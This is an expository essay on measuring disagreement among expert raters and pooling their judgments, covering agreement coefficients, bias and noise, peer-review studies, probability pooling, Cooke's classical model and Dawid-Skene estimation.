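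| Measure | What data it suits | Result for the original table |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | categories | 40% of pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | two assessors, same items, categories | −0.14 for assessors 1 and 4 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | any number of assessors, with gaps; categories, grades or numbers | 0.56 |
| Intraclass correlation | numbers | 0.62 |
| Intraclass correlation without strictness | numbers, if the same people rate every item | 0.84 |

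A project that reports "agreement of 0.84" therefore needs to say which measure it used.

### Finding the item behind the disagreement

After the correction for strictness, all the remaining disagreement is about C, but this can't be inferred from an alpha of 0.80. Suppose assessors 4 and 5 had originally given C a 3, so they were one grade below the others on every country. The observed disagreement would again be 0.6, and alpha would be 0.84. The coefficient is nearly the same whether the platform has a serious dispute about one country or two slightly strict assessors.

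To find C, the platform needs a figure for each item. *When Experts Disagree* recommends a measure called r<sub>wg</sub>:

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − *s*² / σ²

Here *s*² is the variance of the ratings the item received, and σ² is the variance they would have if assessors picked grades at random. With five equally likely grades, σ² is (5² − 1)/12 = 2. In the original table, A, B and D each have a variance of 0.3 and score 0.85. C has a variance of 2.7 and scores −0.35, which is usually set to zero. Many researchers treat scores above 0.7 as strong agreement and scores below 0.5 as weak.

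Comparing ratings with a random baseline overstates agreement, because experts who know little tend to choose grades near the middle. *When Experts Disagree* allowed for this and found no measurable agreement on between 10 and 17 per cent of the party positions in four rounds of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Item-level scores showed that experts readily agreed on the German party Die Linke's position on redistribution, but hardly agreed on its position on multiculturalism or the environment.

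Spread alone doesn't show whether grades form one loose cluster or two separate groups. After the correction, C's grades are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2. The grades 4, 3, 3, 3 and 1 have the same variance, so both sets get an r<sub>wg</sub> of 0.4, even though the first is split between 4 and 2 and most of the second are 3s.

In 2001, the political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed a measure that reflects the shape of the distribution. It is 1 if everyone chooses the same grade, 0 if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale, and −1 if half the assessors choose the lowest grade and half the highest. In the original table, A, B and D score 0.8 and C scores −0.13. With so few assessors, two peaks can easily arise by chance, so the simplest precaution is to publish how many people chose each grade.

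### Bias and noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) divides error in another way. *Bias* is the average error, and *noise* is the variation around that average. As *Precision in the Face of Noise* summarises it:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

"System noise" is the total variation between assessors who judge the same items. In Galton's ox competition, the mean guess was exactly right, so the crowd had no bias and the error was all noise. The components match the sources of disagreement fairly well:

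| Component | Meaning | Usual source | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | the assessors are wrong on average | evidence or expectations they share | an answer key |
| Level noise | some assessors are stricter than others | different thresholds | assessors who rate several of the same items |
| Pattern noise | an assessor is unusually high or low on particular items | different evidence, readings, weights or values | assessors who rate several of the same items |
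| Occasion noise (part of pattern noise) | an assessor would answer differently on another day | slips, tiredness, mood | the same assessor rating an item twice |

When there are few items, splitting disagreement into level noise and pattern noise can make one large dispute look like strictness. In the original table, the average squared distance of a grade from its country's mean is 0.72. Of this, 0.54 is level noise, because assessors 4 and 5 average 1.5 and the others average 3. The remaining 0.18 is pattern noise, so strictness seems to explain three quarters of the disagreement. But the gap between the two groups is only one grade on A, B and D, and the larger gap on C raises the average to 1.5. If the platform added 1.5 to every grade from assessors 4 and 5, those assessors would look too lenient on A, B and D.

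Peer reviewers differ much less in strictness than in their opinions of individual papers. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance of about 6,000 scores from the 2014 NeurIPS conference into 1.28 for quality that all reviewers recognised, 0.24 for how strict each reviewer was, and 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion of a given paper. Correcting for strictness would therefore remove only about a sixth of the variance due to disagreement between reviewers.

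After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed some of the senior reviewers what the other committee had written and asked them about the disagreement. Respondents called the paper a borderline case with no real dispute in 48 per cent of answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee had been right in 7 per cent. In some cases, one committee had found a mistaken proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed. In others, both committees knew the same facts but disagreed about how much the contribution was worth. The organisers received feedback on only 99 of the 203 papers, and the people who responded may have been more diligent than the rest.

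Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise is "the unwanted variability in professional judgments", and that variability is sometimes harmless or even desirable. His example of noise is two doctors who give different diagnoses, since at least one must be wrong. Two reviewers who weigh novelty and rigour differently also produce pattern noise under the formula, but a journal may want both opinions, and it can't use the formula to decide whether it should.

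### Items that are too much alike

A coefficient also depends on which items the assessors rate. If the platform leaves out D, the only country that all five consider bad, the alpha of the original table falls from 0.56 to 0.04, even though no rating has changed. The observed disagreement rises somewhat, to 2.2, but alpha falls mainly because A, B and C are so similar that the expected disagreement drops to 2.29.

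Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two ICLR reviewers' first opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.22 in 2025. It fell because the variance between papers dropped from 0.73 to 0.49, as fewer papers got clearly high scores and more were near the borderline. The number of papers had also more than doubled, but if overwork had made reviewers careless, the variance among the scores of a single paper would probably have risen, and it fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. We can't tell from the scores whether the papers had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give top marks.

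### Near-zero agreement on business ideas

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, asked experts to score about 300 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in the field, and a written description of each grade. Even so, alpha was close to zero or negative on most criteria, as the results for two of the three fields show:

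| Criterion | Language technology (12 experts) | Materials chemistry (4 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| User need | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

A negative alpha means that two experts' scores for the same idea differed more, on average, than two scores picked at random. When alpha is this low, one expert's score is almost no help in predicting another's, so a company that relies on a single expert mostly learns that expert's personal opinion.

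Hirota and colleagues had AI models predict an expert's scores from examples of scores by either that expert or other experts. The models usually did better with the expert's own past scores, which suggests that the experts had fairly stable personal standards and weren't just guessing. This held on five of the six criteria even when the models only had to predict which ideas the expert would score in their top half, which doesn't depend on how strict the expert is overall. But the predictions were often poor, so the scores were probably also quite noisy.

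The design may also have lowered alpha. Experts scored most criteria only for ideas that had passed an earlier test, so the weakest ideas were missing and the rest were more alike. Hirota and colleagues report better agreement on which ideas were above average than on exact scores. However, they measured this by the overlap between two experts' selections. That overlap would be about a third even if each expert picked half of the ideas at random, so it isn't directly comparable with an alpha of zero.

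### How TASTE reached 77 per cent

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. There is no answer key for this, so the study used the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes alone with each proposal and another four to discuss it.

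At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that met two main conditions after the discussion. One researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. For the 92 pairs in the final test, the team estimates that other researchers would match the label 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model matched it 60 per cent of the time.

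The 77 per cent figure is approximate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared scores that might have come from two different people. Agreement was 83 per cent for the 50 pairs where they could use one person's scores for both proposals. Both figures describe pairs that somebody found easy to tell apart, so 53 per cent is a better guide for an ordinary pair.

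Baig and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the recorded discussions by the cause of the disagreement. In 17 per cent of cases one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion should resolve disagreements like these. In 23 per cent the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work, and in 21 per cent they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A reader can't tell from an agreement rate of 53 per cent which of these causes was most common.

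Discussion alone did not bring researchers into closer agreement with people outside their conversation. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with the other pair, who discussed the same proposal separately, was 53 per cent before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards. It rose only among researchers who were strongly confident, from 59 to 68 per cent. Similarly, the correlation between the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

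At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after they had read the authors' replies and each other's reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated score changes like these without adding new information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that deserved a place fell from 61 to 58 per cent. The higher correlation at ICLR is therefore not evidence that selection improved, though it may well have, because real replies do contain information.

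## Combining ratings by averages, medians and track record

Country C received three 4s and two 1s. The mean is 2.8, although nobody gave the country a 2 or a 3. The median is 4, and it would still be 4 if assessors 4 and 5 had both chosen 0 or both chosen 3, so it doesn't reflect how bad those two think the situation is. The mode, the most common grade, is also 4.

The mean, median and mode are each the best summary by a different standard. The mean minimizes the total squared distance to the ratings, so a distant rating can move it a lot. If a few errors are enormous, averaging may not help at all. The median minimizes the total distance without squaring, and depends only on how many ratings lie on either side of it. The mode matches as many ratings as possible, however far off the rest are. When the ratings form a single cluster, the choice rarely matters much. For country A, the mean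 is 3.6 and the median and mode are both 4.

When a panel is split, the median can be less stable than the mean, although people often recommend the median because one eccentric assessor can't move it far. If assessors 1 and 2 left the platform, C's median would drop from 4 to 1, while its mean would drop only from 2.8 to 2.

### Parties that split the experts

In *When Experts Disagree*, the political scientists René Lindstädt, Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin argue against using the mean. For example, experts placed the French Front National's economic policy almost everywhere on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), but most put it either at about 2 or 3 or between 8 and 10. Taking the mean makes the party appear centre-right, much like Poland's Civic Platform, which the experts agreed was centre-right. A far-right party that promises subsidies and state intervention can look left-wing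 or right-wing on economics, depending on what one counts. They argue that the best guess is therefore in one of the two clusters, not in the middle, where the fewest experts put the party.

The mean is also biased at the ends of the scale. If a party's true position is 10, the top of the scale, an expert who misjudges it can only place it too low. These errors pull the mean towards the middle, and adding more experts doesn't remove the bias.

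They simulated 100 parties with known positions and panels of 5 to 20 experts, rounding the experts' noisy ratings to whole numbers between 0 and 10. The mean was biased at every panel size. The median recovered the true positions almost perfectly. The mode did best with 15 experts and overshot with 20. In another simulation, about a third of the experts placed some of the extreme parties on the opposite side of the scale, rating a party at 8 as if it were at 2. All three measures did worse, but the mean did worst by far.

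The opposite result follows largely from how they defined the truth. They say that neither group of experts is wrong about a party like the Front National, but they count the majority's view as the true position, so any summary that follows the majority will do well. For country C, this would mean assuming that the three assessors who chose 4 read the question correctly, which is what is in dispute.

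The median also did poorly in most conditions of Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations. The scale may be part of the reason. The median of five grades on a five-grade scale has to be one of those grades, so it discards more information than the median of 15 ratings on an eleven-point scale.

The choice between mean, median and mode can change published findings. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, replacing the mean with the median or mode changed the order of the parties in between 20 and 50 per cent of countries, depending on the year and the policy. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin also reran a 2014 study which had found that when experts see a party shift its position on European integration, citizens tend to see the shift too. The estimated effect shrank to 57 per cent of its original size with medians and 41 per cent with modes, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The original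 finding may still be right, because a median of whole-number ratings often doesn't change when a party moves only slightly, which would weaken the result even if citizens do notice such moves.

### Pooling two probabilities

The same problem arises with probabilities, where more exact answers are possible. Suppose one forecaster gives a government a 0.9 chance of surviving the year and another gives it 0.5. An *opinion pool* is a formula that combines such judgments into one probability.

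The *linear pool* is an average, with or without weights. With equal weights it gives (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70.

The *geometric mean of odds* converts the probabilities to odds first. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean of 9 and 1 is √(9 × 1) = 3, and odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.)

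*Extremizing* pushes the pooled probability further from 50 per cent. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 3 (75 per cent) become 3<sup>1.5</sup> = 5.2 (84 per cent).

The best answer depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose both started at 50 per cent, and one still says 0.5 because they have found nothing relevant. If the other has good reasons for saying 0.9, the combined probability should be 0.9, since the first forecaster's lack of evidence is no reason to doubt the second. In general, people who start at 50 per cent and have entirely separate evidence should multiply their odds. Here the combined odds are 9 × 1 = 9, the square of their geometric mean, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9.

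At the other extreme, both forecasters have the same evidence and each misreads it slightly. There is no extra evidence to add up, so the plain geometric mean, with a power of 1, is reasonable. A power of 1.5 is a compromise for forecasters whose evidence partly overlaps. The linear pool suits someone who thinks one of the forecasters has the right probability but doesn't know which.

The base rate also matters. If only 20 per cent of governments like this one survive the year, the forecaster who says 0.5 has found strong evidence for survival. Extremizing should then push the result away from 0.2 instead of 0.5. The same power of 1.5 now gives 0.91.

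None of the three rules has every property one might want. Suppose the government passes its budget, and both forecasters consider this three times as likely if the government is going to survive as if it isn't. Ideally, the result should be the same whether the forecasters update before the platform pools their forecasts or the platform updates the pooled forecast. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.90 either way. This property is called being "externally Bayesian", and Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, mention that people have recommended geometric pooling because of it. The linear pool gives 0.86 if the forecasters update first and 0.88 if the platform does. The extremized odds give 0.96 and 0.94.

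The geometric mean has a different weakness. Suppose the platform splits "the government falls" into two outcomes:

| Outcome | One forecaster | The other | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Loses a confidence vote | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Resigns | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Neither forecaster has changed their mind about whether the government will survive, but the geometric pool has risen from 0.75 to 0.83 only because the form has an extra line. A single forecaster who says 0 can also make the geometric pool 0, so analysts usually change such answers to slightly above 0.

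Extremizing can change a forecast even when everyone agrees on it. If both forecasters say 0.75, the result is 0.84. This makes sense if they have different reasons for their confidence, but not if they based their forecasts on the same newspaper article.

| Rule | Result for 0.9 and 0.5 | When it makes sense | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.70 | one forecaster is right, but nobody knows which | the same answer whether updating comes before or after pooling |
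| Geometric mean of odds | 0.75 | forecasters share their evidence and misread it slightly | the same answer however the form divides the outcomes |
| Extremized odds (power 1.5) | 0.84 | forecasters have partly different evidence | keeping a probability that everyone agrees on |

### Twenty-one rules on real forecasts

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 rules for combining probabilities. In one of its three datasets, 25 people, mostly young researchers, judged whether 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The other two came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and covered 155 and 304 questions about world events. Only six rules could be applied to all three datasets, because some rules needed information the tournament hadn't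 collected.

The best rule overall was an extremized average, which ranked first on at least three of the four performance measures in every dataset. It takes the plain average and moves it away from 0.5 along a curve, which for the replication data turns an average of 0.70 into 0.94. The plain average was the worst rule on at least two of the measures in each dataset, and the median was among the worst on at least one.

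But the rules differed little in accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. This score is based on the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Average scores ran from 0.11 to 0.15 on the replication data and from 0.09 to 0.10 on the 155 world events. Hanea and colleagues also chose the shape of the curve using the same outcomes they scored it on, which gave it an advantage over the plain average. A project that doesn't know the outcomes has to borrow a curve from similar questions.

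Extremizing also depends on the average being on the right side of 50 per cent, which it was more than 84 per cent of the time in these datasets. If an average of 0.70 is on the right side, the curve cuts its squared error from 0.09 to almost zero, but if it is on the wrong side, the error grows from 0.49 to 0.88. The plain average would do better on questions where most experts share a misconception.

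The median may have performed poorly because of how the groups worked. In two of the datasets, people gave an estimate, discussed it with their group and then revised it privately. Someone who still holds an unusual opinion after the discussion may have a good reason, and taking the median discards that opinion. In the dataset without this procedure, the median did slightly better than the mean.

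Many of the other rules gave extra weight to people who showed some sign of being good forecasters, such as narrow ranges of uncertainty, long comments, a willingness to change their minds or a good score on a quiz about statistics and research methods. Most of these rules beat the plain average, but by so little that Hanea and colleagues doubt the extra information is worth collecting.

### How Cooke's classical model works

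Roger Cooke's classical model uses a more direct sign, which is how well the expert does on questions from the same field. It is mainly for unknown quantities, such as how much an ice sheet will add to sea levels, and it works as follows:

1. The organisers write *seed questions*, usually about ten. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For every question, whether a seed or a real one, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the answer lies below the lowest number, a 50 per cent chance that it lies below the middle one (the expert's median) and a 95 per cent chance that it lies below the highest.
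3. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers should fall in them.
4. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the seed answers fit this pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. *Information* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert who always answers "between zero and a billion" may be accurate but isn't much use.
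6. The expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, but anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.
7. The answer to each real question is a linear pool of the experts' distributions, using these weights.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One of the panel's seed questions was how many of 11,277 minced beef samples tested in 2016 contained Salmonella. The answer was 200.

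Statistical accuracy is the chance of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the expert's probabilities were right. The formula for the mismatch is

*G* = 2*N* × the sum over the four intervals of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have. If the probabilities are right, *G* approximately follows a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

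Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions. One, nine, nine and one of the true answers should fall in the four intervals, but five fall in each. So *s* is always 0.25, and

*G* = 40 × (0.25 ln 5 + 0.25 ln 0.556 + 0.25 ln 0.556 + 0.25 ln 5) = 20.4.

The chance of a *G* this large is about 0.0001, which is the expert's accuracy score. The expert was badly overconfident, since half of the answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of them. The score falls very fast as the fit gets worse:

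| True answers in the four intervals | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

If two experts give equally narrow ranges, one with 2, 8, 8, 2 gets more than 4,000 times the weight of one with 5, 5, 5, 5. Information varies much less than accuracy. Halving the width of every range only roughly doubles the information score, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrower ranges.

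With so few seed questions, the chi-squared curve is only a rough approximation. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, reply that the score only has to detect large differences between experts, and that such differences usually exist. Cooke and colleagues report that about three quarters of the 530 experts in their data would fail the accuracy test at the usual 5 per cent level.

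Pooling whole distributions, as the classical model does, can give a very different answer from averaging the experts' numbers. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. This repeats the mistake of giving country C a grade that nobody chose, and adds false precision. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' ranges in the result. For the beef question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to the true answer of 200, even with equal weights.

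### Whether track-record weights improve the answers

Cooke and colleagues tested the classical model on 49 studies since 2006, in which 530 experts had answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. Their baseline was the average of the experts' medians, which is what most people would calculate if they had only asked for best guesses. They compared how far each method's answer was from the truth:

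| Method | Improvement reported | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | baseline | baseline |
| Median of the pooled distributions, equal weights | 46% | 32% |
| Median of the pooled distributions, track-record weights | 65% | 39% |

The reported figures mean the baseline's errors were typically 1.46 and 1.65 times as large as those of the other methods, so the reduction in error is smaller than it may sound. Most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were and pooling their distributions, which required no testing of the experts. Adding track-record weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12 per cent.

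These comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results. In a stricter test, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80 per cent of each study's seed questions and judged the results on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Track-record weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their forecasts had slightly lower statistical accuracy, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but were considerably more informative.

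This test measured performance as accuracy times information, the same score that the classical model uses to set the weights, so it could be biased in the model's favour. However, Colson and Cooke report that when Justin Eggstaff and colleagues analysed older studies, the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. Those predictions were for questions that had not been used to set the weights.

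Earlier tests had mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the weights would work on new questions, found in 2008 that they did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. A year later, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. Both tests left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and predicted the missing answer.

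Cooke objects that this test is unfair to the weights. In Cooke's example, one expert says a coin's chance of heads is 0.8, and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts get equal weight, and the pooled probability is 0.5. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the expert who said 0.8 gets four times the other's weight, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 0.32. The test then penalises the model for giving a low probability to the missing tail. Leaving out a head has the same effect in reverse.

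The bias is real, but the example also shows how easily the weights can change. Colson and Cooke say that leaving out a single seed question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more, so a project with only ten seed questions should not read much into the exact weights.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts with high scores were just lucky by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy score should be in the top 5 per cent of shuffles in two or three of the 49 studies. It was in the top 5 per cent in 20. The differences between experts are evidently real in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may explain them in about a fifth.

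### When one expert gets nearly all the weight

Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, object that the classical model often gives all the weight to a single expert, which seems to defeat the purpose of asking a panel. Colson and Cooke found that this happened in 12 of the 33 studies they examined, using the version of the weights most common in practice. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed a study of political violence in which one expert got 98.2 per cent of the weight, although all 15 experts who had answered every seed question, including that one, had accuracy scores below 0.001.

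In Cooke's data, weighting experts by track record typically scored 2.0 times as high as equal weighting on the held-out questions in studies where one expert got all the weight, and 1.4 times as high in the others. If one panel member is much better than the rest, it is sensible to listen mostly to that person.

But the cut-off may leave too few experts with any real weight. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions. With the cut-off, the combined forecast relied on the equivalent of fewer than two experts, and on new questions it was at best about 6 per cent better than equal weights and sometimes slightly worse. When Calleo kept the weights but dropped the cut-off, the forecast relied on the equivalent of about three to five experts and beat equal weights by 13 to 19 per cent.

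Nane and Cooke found a similar pattern on the seed questions from the 49 real studies. In the middle-ranking study, the average error was 84 per cent of the true value with equal weights, 60 per cent with the cut-off and 55 per cent without it. They keep the cut-off because, with enough seed questions, it guarantees that experts get the best score by reporting what they believe. A platform whose volunteers have little to gain from a high weight could probably do without this guarantee.

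Concentrated weights are a more serious problem when the disagreement is legitimate. Suppose the platform asks its five assessors how many deaths in custody various official inquiries found, and assessor 4 does far better than the others. This would be a good reason to trust assessor 4 about how many people the police killed in country C, but not to adopt assessor 4's opinion on whether killings by a militia count or how many killings are "a few". Seed questions can't test these opinions, because they have no correct answer, but a weighted average of the grades would still give assessor 4 more say over them.

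### Seed questions with a common cause

The accuracy score treats every seed question as a separate test, but Calleo points out in an October 2026 paper that they often aren't. Eight of the 21 seed questions in the political violence study asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region of the world. If that year was unexpectedly violent everywhere, an expert with reasonable expectations would guess too low on all eight, and the formula would count that one surprise as eight mistakes.

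In Calleo's simulations, the usual test should have rejected 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts. When the seed questions were strongly related, it rejected 25 per cent with 20 questions and 68 per cent with 100. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the problem worse because the apparent evidence grows much faster than the real evidence.

The simplest correction is to replace *N* in the formula with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. Calleo estimates this number for three studies:

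| Study | Seed questions | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 |

If the 20 questions in the worked example counted as only 11, *G* would fall from 20.4 to 11.2 and the expert's score would rise a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is still poor. In the real panel on political violence, scores also rose by a factor of ten to a hundred, and 13 per cent of the weight moved from the dominant expert to two others, but the panel as a whole still looked badly calibrated.

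The estimates are uncertain, and for the political violence study they range from 8 to 15 depending on how one models the relationships between the questions. A more basic problem is that when every expert underestimates terrorism in 2016, we can't fully tell from a single set of answers whether the year was unusual or the experts were complacent.

Such shared surprises may be common. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Nane and Cooke looked at where the true answers fell within the experts' distributions. Differences between the questions explained 55 per cent of the variation, and differences between the experts less than 2 per cent. Weighting shifts influence from one expert to another, so it can't do much about a question that surprised nearly everyone.

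In the simulations, the correction did not improve the combined forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected scores penalize every expert too much, but they still tend to penalize the worst experts most. The correction is therefore more useful for deciding whether an expert is well calibrated than for setting weights.

### Experts who won't take the test

A platform that depends on volunteers may not be able to calculate weights. Colson and Cooke write that the idea of measuring experts' performance still meets with "(mostly passive)" resistance. Seed questions also take time, especially when the real questions ask for the probability of an event. Hanea and colleagues explain that measuring someone's skill at such forecasts takes many more seed questions than measuring their skill at estimating quantities. For the replication forecasts, they used the optional quiz instead,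 but its scores correlated only weakly with accuracy.

More encouragingly, most of V-Dem's returning experts rate the optional vignettes. But vignettes have no right answers, so nobody can fail them. A test of knowledge might put off the same people who dislike clicking Yes or No in the Database of Religious History.

The platform would also have to decide how to weight people who skip the test. If they get no weight, the platform may lose the ratings of the only person who knows country D. If they get an average weight, anyone who expects to do badly is better off skipping the test.

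Equal weights avoid all this, and pooling distributions with equal weights brings most of the improvement in Cooke's data. Wilson and colleagues propose one of several other methods that don't need seed questions. A decision maker starts with an initial opinion and updates it, treating the experts' judgments as evidence. Analysts can group experts who gave similar reasons, so that five people who rely on the same argument don't count as five independent opinions. On 45 older studies, this method beat both equal weights and the classical model.

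However, that comparison used the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for giving a high probability to what happened. Nane and Cooke think this is the wrong measure. In their example, two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, with 100 at 5 per cent, 100 at 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1 per cent of the days with a forecast below 50 per cent and on 99 per cent of the days with a forecast above it. The second forecaster is very poorly calibrated, since it almost never rains after a forecast of 45 per cent, but gets better logarithmic and Brier scores.

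Nane and Cooke see this as a flaw in the scores. But the badly calibrated forecaster, who is on the right side of 50 per cent 99 times out of 100, is much more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The calibrated forecaster is more useful to someone who has to take the numbers at face value, for instance to calculate an insurance premium. So whether Wilson and colleagues' method is better than Cooke's depends partly on how people will use the forecasts.

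## Weighing answers when nobody knows the right one

Cooke's weights depend on seed questions with known answers. V-Dem's model instead estimates each expert's reliability from the ratings themselves and gives less weight to erratic experts. Simpler methods also estimate reliability from the ratings, for questions with a few fixed answers, such as Yes and No. Without known answers, V-Dem's model and these simpler methods have to rely on an assumption, usually that assessors who agree with one another are more likely to be right.

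### Estimating the answers and the errors in turn

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from medical records, where observers may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows the patient's true condition. If we knew the right answers, we could count each observer's mistakes. If we knew how often each observer makes mistakes, we could work out which answers are probably right. We know neither, so the method starts with a guess and goes back and forth:

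1. For each item, treat the majority's answer as correct.
2. Work out how often each assessor gives each answer when the correct one is Yes, and when it is No.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item's answer is Yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

People who collect labels from online crowds still use this method. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that implements it, describes the same two alternating steps.

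Suppose three historians, Ruth, Sam and Tom, each say whether 20 cults taught punishment after death. The majority chooses Yes for ten cults and No for the other ten. Step 2 gives these counts:

| Historian | Said Yes when the majority said Yes | Said Yes when the majority said No |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sam | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tom | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For one of the cults, Sam and Tom said Yes and Ruth said No. Sam says Yes 90 per cent of the time when the answer is Yes and 40 per cent of the time when it is No, so his Yes multiplies the odds of Yes by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Tom's does the same. Ruth's No divides the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Starting from even odds, this gives

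odds of Yes = 2.25 × 2.25 / 9 = 0.56, or a probability of 36 per cent.

After one round the method has therefore overruled the majority, and a second round lowers the probability to 22 per cent.

Ruth's answer isn't always the more probable one. For another cult, only Ruth said Yes, and the probability of Yes is only 20 per cent. Sam and Tom say Yes so readily that it means little, but a No from them is strong evidence. This is why the method estimates separate error rates for each true answer instead of one overall score.

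The method assumes that every item has one right answer, that each assessor's error rates are the same for every item, and that assessors make their mistakes independently. If Sam and Tom both learned about a cult from the same bad textbook, the method treats their shared mistake as two independent pieces of evidence. The ratings would also fit equally well if the right answers were all reversed, with Yes and No swapped, and all three historians were usually wrong. The method rules this out only by starting from the majority's answers.

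### Measuring competence by agreement

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about their own culture and get different answers. James Boster led Aguaruna people through their gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again, so Boster concluded that agreement was a sign of knowledge. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) turned this idea into a mathematical model, which became known as *cultural consensus theory*.

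In the model, each person's *competence* is the share of the answers they know, and they guess the rest. Suppose two people with competences *x* and *y* answer true-or-false questions. They both know the answer to a share *xy* of the questions and always agree on those. On the rest, at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time. This gives

share of matching answers = *xy* + (1 − *xy*)/2

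which means that

*xy* = 2 × share of matching answers − 1.

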